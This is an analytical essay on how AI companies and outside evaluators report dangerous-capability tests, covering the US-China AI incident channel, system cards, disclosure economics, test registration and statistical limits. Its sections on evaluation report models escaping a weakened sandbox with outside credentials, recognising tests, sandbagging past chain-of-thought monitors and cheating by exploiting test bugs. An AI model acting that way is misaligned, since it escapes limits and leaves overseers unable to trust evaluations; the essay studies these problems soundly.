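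If a government learns that its rival's models can find flaws in military software, it may spend heavily to acquire the same ability. Belfield acknowledges a commercial version of this problem, in which competitors who know when a company's training run will end bring forward their own releases. The stakes are higher between states, and the country that announces an ability may feel that it has given up its lead.

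But silence can also encourage a race, because a government that lacks information has to act on its suspicions. Suppose a government suspects its rival of having a new ability on ten occasions and is right on three. Without reports, it can't tell which three, so it puts the chance at 30 per cent each time. If it is nervous enough to start a crash programme at 20 per cent, it will start ten, and honest reports would cut this to three. If it starts a programme only when the chance reaches 50 per cent, it will start none without reports, and honest reports would raise this to three.

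So honest reporting calms governments that would otherwise assume the worst, but it provokes those that would otherwise have relaxed. The objection is strongest when a rival doesn't suspect that an ability exists, and weakest when the rival is already racing to match it. The United States and China look more like the second case. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Companies also advertise what their models can do, so a safety report usually reveals less to a rival than the objection implies. Unreleased models are an exception, and the concern about them is reasonable.

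The calculation also assumes that the reports are honest. A rival that expects false denials will not stop any programme when told that an ability is absent, but may still start one when told that it is present. Publication would then cause the harm that critics fear and bring very little of the benefit.

Shoker and colleagues offer the partial solution that states exchange research on a model's safety but withhold research on its performance, since the two are to some extent separate. This works for a method of checking refusals but not for capability evaluations, because their purpose is to measure performance. Belfield proposes giving the sensitive details only to the home government, which protects that country's lead but leaves the rival as uncertain as before.

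No study has measured how governments respond to published evaluations. The case for reporting seems stronger for models already on sale, because rivals can test them anyway. Before reporting on an unreleased model, a government would have to consider what its rival already suspects.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a separate channel for communicating about incidents, a first step towards exchanging warnings. They had discussed AI during trade talks earlier that month, in what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on the subject, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

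The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical. Both said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while China called it "AI". The White House said the next exchange would occur by November, and China said it would occur in November. The leaders' remarks differed more. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

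The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define an incident or say what information each side would provide, as the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) noted. By mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

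Testing was on the agenda, at least on the American side. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging best practices is close to the workshop's idea of publishing procedures, but Bessent did not promise to share the results of particular tests or to give notice of them.

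Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

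AI therefore came up between the two leaders in the promised month, but it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention neither a separate session of the dialogue nor any exchange of testing practices. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

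An incident channel also differs from advance notice because it would carry a warning after something had gone wrong, such as a model under test escaping and attacking a foreign computer. With advance notice, the computer's owner might already know that a test was under way and be slower to suspect a deliberate attack. The 1988 missile agreement provides for this kind of notice. Neither government's September statement mentions anything similar for AI tests.

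Analysts in the United States have mostly discussed when a government should use the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover many break-ins that did no lasting damage, which a government would not have to report under Chan's standard.

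Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If either affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, she would want both leaders told quickly. The victim may not be able to tell an accident from an attack, so it would depend heavily on what the other government is willing to explain.

Public proposals from China are less specific. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese service (2026). Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should put the leaders' understandings into practice, but he did not specifically address AI tests. Chinese academics have gone further in unofficial meetings. Bucknall and colleagues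 report that participants in one recent dialogue with Western counterparts identified methods for verifying claims about AI systems as a possible area for cooperation.

Even a well-designed channel fails if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, China's armed forces refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. One explanation that Shoker and colleagues record is that Chinese officials fear being blamed for a mistake or for bringing bad news to their superiors. Agreed triggers could help, because an official who has to report a certain kind of incident takes less personal risk in reporting it. Triolo also suggests giving the job to dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions, who could handle routine alerts without first deciding whether to involve a minister.

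McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he sees the dialogue as a useful confidence-building measure. Triolo believes the channel could remain useful in tense periods if the two sides can protect the sensitive information shared through it. But he says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

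## What a developer's own system card tells a reader

Until governments have such systems, most of what outsiders know about a model's dangerous abilities comes from the company that built it, usually in the system card. These documents have grown long, and Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) has more than 200 pages on subjects from hacking to the model's apparent welfare. Anthropic also ran most of the tests in it. A company that tests its own model chooses the tests, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and judges what the scores mean, so a reader has to check each of those choices before relying on the conclusion.

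### A biology test, from task to verdict

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (22 September 2026) puts the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. The company reasons that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that kept that model below CB-2. A reader who doubts the verdict on Mythos 5.1 will therefore get little help from the verdict on Opus 5.5.

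Anthropic's next card, for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, describes a more direct test. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each new card, quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Participants used the model to work on scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths, and graders scored their reports. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that someone without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

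The model saved people a great deal of time in producing plans, but the plans probably wouldn't work. Anthropic concluded that it was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but poor at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered. A rare expert would be good at both of those judgments, so it was reasonable to keep the model below CB-2.

The human baseline is weaker because neither of its figures comes from a comparison group that did the work without the model. Graders estimated the 15 days, and the participants guessed how they would have managed alone. The teams also reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, so a better-equipped group might have got more out of the same model.

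Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that readers need to know what higher number would have changed it, such as whether 5 out of 10 would have been enough if 3 was too low. Without that number, a company can call each new model a modest improvement on the last and never find that it has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of GPT-6 Astra's launch, does not mention biology. The company's August 2025 card for GPT-5 shows how it can report a biology test. OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves. The scientists then wrote three questions about each protocol, introducing mistakes that would make the procedure fail. Twelve other experts took the test as a baseline, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 per cent, as an indicative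 threshold.

This baseline is much more reliable than an estimate, but with only twelve experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, and a different twelve might have shifted it by several points. The threshold also didn't determine the model's classification. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The card showed readers how OpenAI had measured the model's skill at troubleshooting, but they had to trust the company's judgement about how much that skill would help a would-be attacker.

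### Similar hacking scores, different verdicts

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model tries to turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's Astra scored 42.4 per cent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39 per cent. Mowshowitz notes that some of the tasks have no solution. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical, its highest level for cybersecurity, while Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Tier 2, the equivalent level in its own scheme.

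The definitions explain at least part of the difference. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted shortly before the launch, explains that a model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires a model to conduct whole cyber operations autonomously, develop novel offensive capabilities, and adapt to keep its foothold in a network. A model could easily meet OpenAI's description and fall short of Anthropic's, so a reader can't rank the two models by their official levels. A reader can't safely rank them by their scores either, unless the companies gave their models the same number of attempts, time and tools.

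When OpenAI first warned about Astra in August, it cited expert assessments as well as its internal evaluations. Including them was sensible, given OpenAI's doubts about Astra's perfect score on another benchmark, but expert opinion is harder for an outsider to check than a score.

Anthropic reports results for Mythos 5.2 on CVE Rediscovery, a test containing 1,829 vulnerabilities that other people had already found and published. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the scores as 89.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, and calls this a relative increase of 10.2 per cent. Opus 5.5 missed about 342 vulnerabilities and Mythos 5.2 missed about 190, a reduction of 44 per cent, which may be a better guide to progress near the top of the scale. Because the vulnerabilities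 were already public, a reader would also want to know how many of them could have been in Mythos 5.2's training data.

Anthropic adds that, according to a security firm, every other frontier model the firm tested had missed one in six of the bugs that Mythos confirmed. Because Anthropic does not name the firm, readers cannot ask it whether one in six means two bugs out of twelve or two hundred out of twelve hundred.

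Mowshowitz raises the same objection to the cyber verdict as to the biology one, that Anthropic should explain what results would have changed its mind. Stating a threshold score helps, but may not be enough. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a simulated covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. Both are real defects, but Anthropic must have known before it began that the targets were simulated, and could have said then that no score would be conclusive.

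### Real cards against the STREAM checklist

The authors of STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, wrote it because reports often contain too little for third parties to vouch for a test's quality. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria in six categories, with model examples of good reporting. It can serve as a checklist for a company writing a card or for a reader marking one. The table sets the two biology tests described above against the six categories. (STREAM's first version is for benchmarks, so it suits OpenAI's test better than Anthropic's exercise with human teams.)

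| Category | What the developer should explain | Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI's test of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which part of making a weapon the test represents, with a sample question | Replacing rare experts in developing something new | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of tasks, and who marked them | Two scenarios, with graders scoring reports | 52 protocols with three questions each, written by scientists |
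| Elicitation | Version tested, safeguards, tools and prompts | People worked with Mythos 5.2, some hampered by its tools | Extra training, tools and prompts where relevant, with a warning that scores are a lower bound |
| Model's performance | Typical score, uncertainty and number of runs | No report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | A percentage for each model |
| Baseline | Who the comparison people were and how they did | Estimates by graders and participants | Twelve experts, with 36.4 per cent at the 80th percentile |
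| Interpretation | What the company concluded and what would have changed its mind | Below CB-2 because of poor judgement, with no triggering score according to Mowshowitz | High, as a precaution |

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from the spring of 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, so each company could have improved its own by following its competitors' examples. All three were weak at providing example test questions and full lists of elicitation conditions.

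The three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what companies disclosed without its list. It can't show how well they ran the tests. A company can earn full marks for a careless test by describing it carefully, or score badly on a good test by leaving out details. Still, a good description lets a reader notice when a test was careless.

The interpretation category also covers details that companies seldom volunteer, such as how long staff had to study the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. A conclusion that staff reached in an afternoon deserves less trust than one they debated for a month, even if the scores are identical.

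### When the model suspects a test

A full account of the test method can still mislead readers if the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced a suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

One of Anthropic's more encouraging results shows the difficulty. The company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off space for running code. The models could complete most of the tasks only by getting out of the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

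Suppose that Mythos 5.2 recognised 85 per cent of the scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in them, but got out of the sandbox in the other 15 per cent as often as Mythos 5.1 did (21 per cent of the time). Its overall rate would be about 3 per cent, almost exactly what Anthropic measured, even though its behaviour had not improved in scenarios it didn't recognise as tests. Opus 5.5 provides some evidence against this explanation, because it scored 3.3 per cent despite voicing suspicion less often. But a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of the model's work inside the company, outside tests and studies of the model's internal workings.

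Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, is a related problem for capability results. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without alerting the monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade these monitors, so the result doesn't show that Astra is inclined to sandbag. The finding raises doubts about low scores but not about the Critical verdict, because a model can't easily fake a skill it lacks.

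For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for sandbagging by having a model grade 1,000 random transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities. If such a check finds nothing, one can be 95 per cent confident that visible sandbagging occurs in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of transcripts. Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a model might sandbag without writing that down. Anthropic answers that a model might sometimes leave out its intention, but is unlikely to do so every time. Anthropic found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but its answer is weaker for that model because it ranked Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its own reasoning.

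Test awareness can greatly reduce the confidence a reader should place in a pass. Imagine 100 models, 30 of them dangerous, and a test that detects 24 of the 30 with no false alarms. Of the 76 models that pass, 6 are dangerous, or about 8 per cent. If half of the 24 recognise the test and hide their abilities, 88 models pass and 18 of them are dangerous, or about 20 per cent. The companies' reports of those passes would look the same in both cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a separate document published in August, lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

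### What silence means

All this assumes the company publishes something. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a seller gains little by withholding information about its product's quality if buyers know it has that information.

Suppose ten developers have models with safety scores from 1 to 10, and each can prove its own score. If none publishes, readers will assume each model has the average score, 5.5, so the developer with the 10 publishes. The average of the remaining nine is 5, so the developer with the 9 publishes too. This continues down the scale until only the developer with the 1 is left, and it gains nothing by publishing. Readers can then infer that a developer that doesn't publish has the worst score.

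The argument holds only if readers are properly sceptical, claims are easy to prove, and readers know that the developer has a result. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985 that when readers don't know whether a company has news, a company with bad news can pass for one with none.

Suppose again that 30 of 100 models are dangerous. Developers test 60 of the models, the tests are perfectly accurate, and developers publish only good results. Of the 60 tested models, 42 are safe, and their developers publish the results. Nothing is published about the 18 dangerous ones or the 40 untested models, 12 of which are also dangerous. That leaves 58 models without published results, of which 30 are dangerous, so a model without a published result has a 52 per cent chance of being dangerous.

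Now suppose a developer announces beforehand that it will test a particular model, and then publishes nothing. The model can't be one of the 42 safe ones or one of the 40 that nobody tested. It must be one of the 18, so the chance that it is dangerous is 100 per cent.

| Chance that the developer tested the model | Chance of danger if it says nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 60% | 52% |
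| 90% | 81% |
| 100%, because it gave notice | 100% |

Advance notice can therefore be valuable even without technical details, because a silent developer can no longer claim that it did not test. The 100 per cent figure assumes that developers publish every good result. If they failed to publish one in ten for innocent reasons, such as a cancelled product, then even with every test announced, 7 safe models and 30 dangerous ones would have no published results, so 81 per cent of the unreported models would be dangerous. A developer that expects bad news could also decline to test, or test privately first and give notice only once it knew that the result would be good.

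AI companies differ from Dye's in that a dangerous result is often good for their business. A high score for finding software flaws alarms regulators but attracts security firms, and a model that fails at every dangerous task may not be much use for difficult ones. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.5* that safety tests are often credible evidence of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the models as built for "the most daunting technical challenges" and invites organisations working on cybersecurity to apply for Mythos.

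OpenAI said it published its August warning about Astra because transparency with the public and security experts was important. There's no need to doubt that, but the warning also told customers that a very capable model was coming. A company has much less commercial reason to publish evidence that its safeguards fail or that its model deceives its users, so a reader should be more worried when it doesn't report on those subjects than when it doesn't report a hacking score.

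### Registering tests in advance

Medicine had the same problem with drug trials. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the American drug regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 trials that the regulator considered positive. Of the other 36, they had left 22 unpublished, presented 11 as though they were positive, and published 3 as the regulator saw them. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, when the regulator's figure was 51 per cent.

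Turner's team could expose this because the companies had registered the trials with the regulator before running them. Leading medical journals have had a similar rule since 2005, refusing to publish a new trial unless its organisers entered it in a public register before enrolling the first patient. The entry records what the researchers will measure, which makes it harder for them to drop a disappointing outcome and promote a better one.

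Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large heart trials funded by one American institute before 2000 showed a significant benefit. Afterwards, when registration had become normal, 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, including the treatments, so registration may not explain all of the drop.

A register for AI tests could work in much the same way. Before a test began, the developer would record the model, the task, the number of attempts, the safeguards in place, the human baseline, the score that would change its decision and the date it would publish the result. That would answer Mowshowitz's objection, and Anthropic would have had to decide in advance whether simulated people could ever provide conclusive evidence of manipulation. STREAM already has a criterion for this kind of information, which covers the results that would have overturned the company's conclusion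 and whether the company committed to them beforehand.

Drug trials are slow, expensive and hard to hide, because they need patients and hospitals. An AI developer can run an unregistered pilot in an afternoon and register the test once it gets a result it likes. Developers also test many versions of a model during training, so a register of every run would be too long to be useful. It would make more sense to register only the tests a developer will use to make a decision about a threshold.

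Testers also need freedom to improve their elicitation as they go. If they find halfway through that a model does far better with a different tool, a rule against using it would make the result less accurate. They could add a dated amendment, as medical researchers do, so readers can see what changed and when.

Registration also needs enforcement. American law requires the organisers of many clinical trials to report results within a year of finishing. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that only 41 per cent of the trials they checked had reported on time, and 64 per cent had reported at all. They could count the missing results because the register listed the trials, but nobody can make a similar count for AI tests.

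### The late and missing cards of 2025

Three releases in 2025 illustrate the problem. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March without a model card, its name for a system card. A Google executive said this was because the company considered the release experimental. Google published a short card on 16 April, after a great many people had already used the model. Critics found the card thin, and Google added more detail later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

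OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. The company later argued that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3, which had a card, and introduced no new ways of interacting with a model. OpenAI also published a web page with safety results for several models, including GPT-4.1. The comparison with o3 has some force, because a weaker model adds little danger if a stronger one is already on sale. But OpenAI still decides which of its models deserve a report, and readers have to trust its decision.

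xAI's release of Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 was the closest to Grossman and Milgrom's case. Grok 4 also had no system card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. His reply gave outsiders more reason to suspect that the results were bad, because they now knew that xAI had results and had not published them.

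xAI published Grok 4's system card on 20 August, after customers had been using the model for six weeks. The card showed that Grok 4 had scored about 60 per cent on a test of practical virology in which expert virologists average 22 per cent. xAI relied on filters to block dangerous requests. The score doesn't prove that xAI held back the card because of it, and other companies' models had also beaten the experts. But until the card came out, customers could not have learned from xAI how much the model knew about virology.

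Companies have since begun to publish their cards more promptly. Anthropic dated its cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to the day of release. OpenAI published Astra's card with the model and now keeps a dated list of changes to it. On 22 September, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its tests of the model's conduct and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Without such a list, a returning reader could not tell whether a score had changed because of the model or the test. The law has also changed, and Anthropic now maintains a compliance framework for the rules in California and the European Union.

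Cards still vary greatly in how much they contain. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, Mowshowitz complained that the model's report described several tests without giving the results. He also found a few such gaps in Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5. In *GPT 5.5* he called OpenAI's card for that model stingy beside Anthropic's. Length is a poor measure of disclosure, since a company can bury an awkward result deep in a long card. But when a company names a test and withholds the score, it puts the reader in much the same position as Hendrycks did, and a sceptical reader will draw the same conclusion.

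### Models at work before they have a card

A company usually publishes a system card when it releases a model, but by then its staff may have been using the model for months. During that time, a model capable of breaking into computer networks could do so from inside the company, or a thief could steal it. Outsiders heard of Astra's possible Critical rating before its release only because OpenAI chose to tell them.

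OpenAI says it tightened its internal controls for Astra and similar models by isolating them more strictly, encrypting saved copies and monitoring everything they did. It says it also introduced tests of a model's conduct that the model must complete before staff can use it. Testing at that stage is sensible, but the public learns the results much later, if at all.

Anthropic's risk reports partly fill the gap because the company does not tie them to a single release. The August 2026 report has sections on unreleased models, one of which it identifies only as "Model 2", and on Anthropic's review before it uses a model internally. Readers can therefore follow the argument about a model's risks before its release.

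A system card can lag behind the models a developer has internally, as happened with Mythos 5.2. When Anthropic released the model, it was already using a newer one, known as Model 4, internally. An outside evaluator had also received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic stated that its use of Mythos 5.2 did not double the pace of its AI research; a doubling would have crossed one of its thresholds. He replies that one estimate put the speed-up at 1.88 times, with a likely range from 1.62 to 2.28, so Anthropic could not rule out a doubling.

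The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. It told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. This is compatible with the card, because the threshold covers either observed or expected progress and the card was about a particular model. But anyone who read only the card would have thought that Anthropic had not yet met the threshold.

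### Detail, attackers and redaction

The objection that detail helps attackers applies to only a few items on the STREAM checklist. A sample question about a dangerous pathogen, or the exact prompts that drew out the answer, could teach an attacker something. The number of attempts, the experts' qualifications, the model version and the score that would have changed the verdict are no use to an attacker.

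The three reports from 2025 were weakest on sample questions and elicitation, the details most likely to be dangerous to publish. Caution may explain part of that, but a company could publish a harmless question of similar difficulty, perhaps about a virus that infects only bacteria. It could also disclose, without printing the prompts, that testers had used 20 attempts and a web browser.

Companies can reserve details that are too dangerous to publish for a fuller, private version. The public version of Anthropic's August report is redacted and includes a section on the scope of the redactions. But private versions can't replace public detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* argues that public detail would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. A government institute with excellent biologists may still miss a statistical mistake that a graduate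 student would have noticed.

The public gains little from a private version of a system card unless people learn who read it and whether that reader found the public version fair. The reader must also be free to say that it wasn't. For example, METR (2026) wrote a summary of its tests of Opus 5.5 that Anthropic could review and edit, though METR approved the final text.

The company should also mark each omission and give the reason for it. An unmarked omission brings back Dye's problem, because readers can't tell whether the company removed dangerous instructions, removed an embarrassing result or never ran the test. In cybersecurity, the company can often also give a date for publishing most of what it withheld, once the software's owner has fixed the flaw and customers have installed the fix. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous stays dangerous, so a redaction in biology may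 have to be permanent.

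## Reports by outside evaluators

When outside evaluators do some of the testing, they may notice what the developer's staff have missed. In July 2025, for example, specialists at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked for ways to attack ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They found two new security flaws and at first thought neither would help an attacker. They then devised a combined attack that succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

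Outsiders still have to use the same imperfect tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research warns that it is very difficult to get results that show much about a model beyond the settings in which it was tested.

### What evaluators need from the developer

Evaluators depend on the developer for most of their material. When the nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without guardrails), the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the company's own programming tools, and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had comparable access in 2025, when it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. TMCnet reports that OpenAI gave the institute versions of its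 models with some protections lifted, internal policy documents, and the chain of thought of its monitoring models. The institute met with OpenAI weekly and sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

What evaluators can conclude from a result depends partly on their access. A tester who has only the public product can't easily tell whether a model lacks an ability or refuses to use it. The chain of thought may show that the model cheated or recognised the test. The developer's records matter most for assessing how staff use a model inside the company, because outsiders can't test that from a distance. To review what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research, METR used five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

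The right to publish has been harder to get. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had accepted the same condition for an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that evaluators needed its approval to publish pre-release findings and that it had the final say over its system cards.

METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the GPT-5.6 Sol post only for confidential material, and that the review did not lead METR to change any conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Few evaluators are this explicit about the developer's right to review their reports. For example, the British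 institute's two posts on Claude Mythos Preview do not make clear whether Anthropic had any such right.

### Three attempts in ten, then six

Those two posts also show that a reported result can depend on a few attempts. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack, The Last Ones, in April 2026, when it succeeded in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The second post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

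Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, the 95 per cent interval for three successes in ten runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. A model whose true success rate was at the lower limit would have a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and one at the upper limit would have the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer. For six successes in ten, the interval is about 26 to 88 per cent. Even for 30 successes in 100 attempts, it is 21 to 40 per cent.

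The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among their 20 attempts, one version would beat the other by three or more about 37 per cent of the time. To have a good chance of telling a true success rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent, the institute would have needed roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each version. At up to 100 million tokens an attempt, that could take four or five billion tokens per version.

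The newer version also finished the institute's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the April version had never done. Cooling Tower represents industrial control systems, but the April version got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. Because the newer version did better on both networks, a real improvement is more likely than the first comparison alone suggests, though its size remains very uncertain.

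This uncertainty does not affect the most important finding, because a single success shows that a model can complete the attack. Failures are much less informative. A model that fails all 20 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 14 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). This is the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit, and the upper end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval would be 17 per cent.

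The intervals also account only for chance variation between attempts. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, so the AI Security Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. More attempts on the same networks would narrow the intervals but would not answer that question.

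### How the scoring rule changes the result

Evaluators often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Length is measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, and METR usually sets the reliability at 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

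The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. The result varied greatly depending on how those attempts were treated.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
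| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and its time horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent and the horizon is above 20 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves four successes in six, or 67 per cent, which also puts the horizon above 20 hours but on much less evidence.

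Each rule for scoring cheating has a defect. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it removes data from several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR published all three figures and did not consider any of them a robust measurement. By the first figure, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the last figure is nearly seven working weeks. Unless a report gives its scoring rule, readers can't safely compare its figure with those in other reports.

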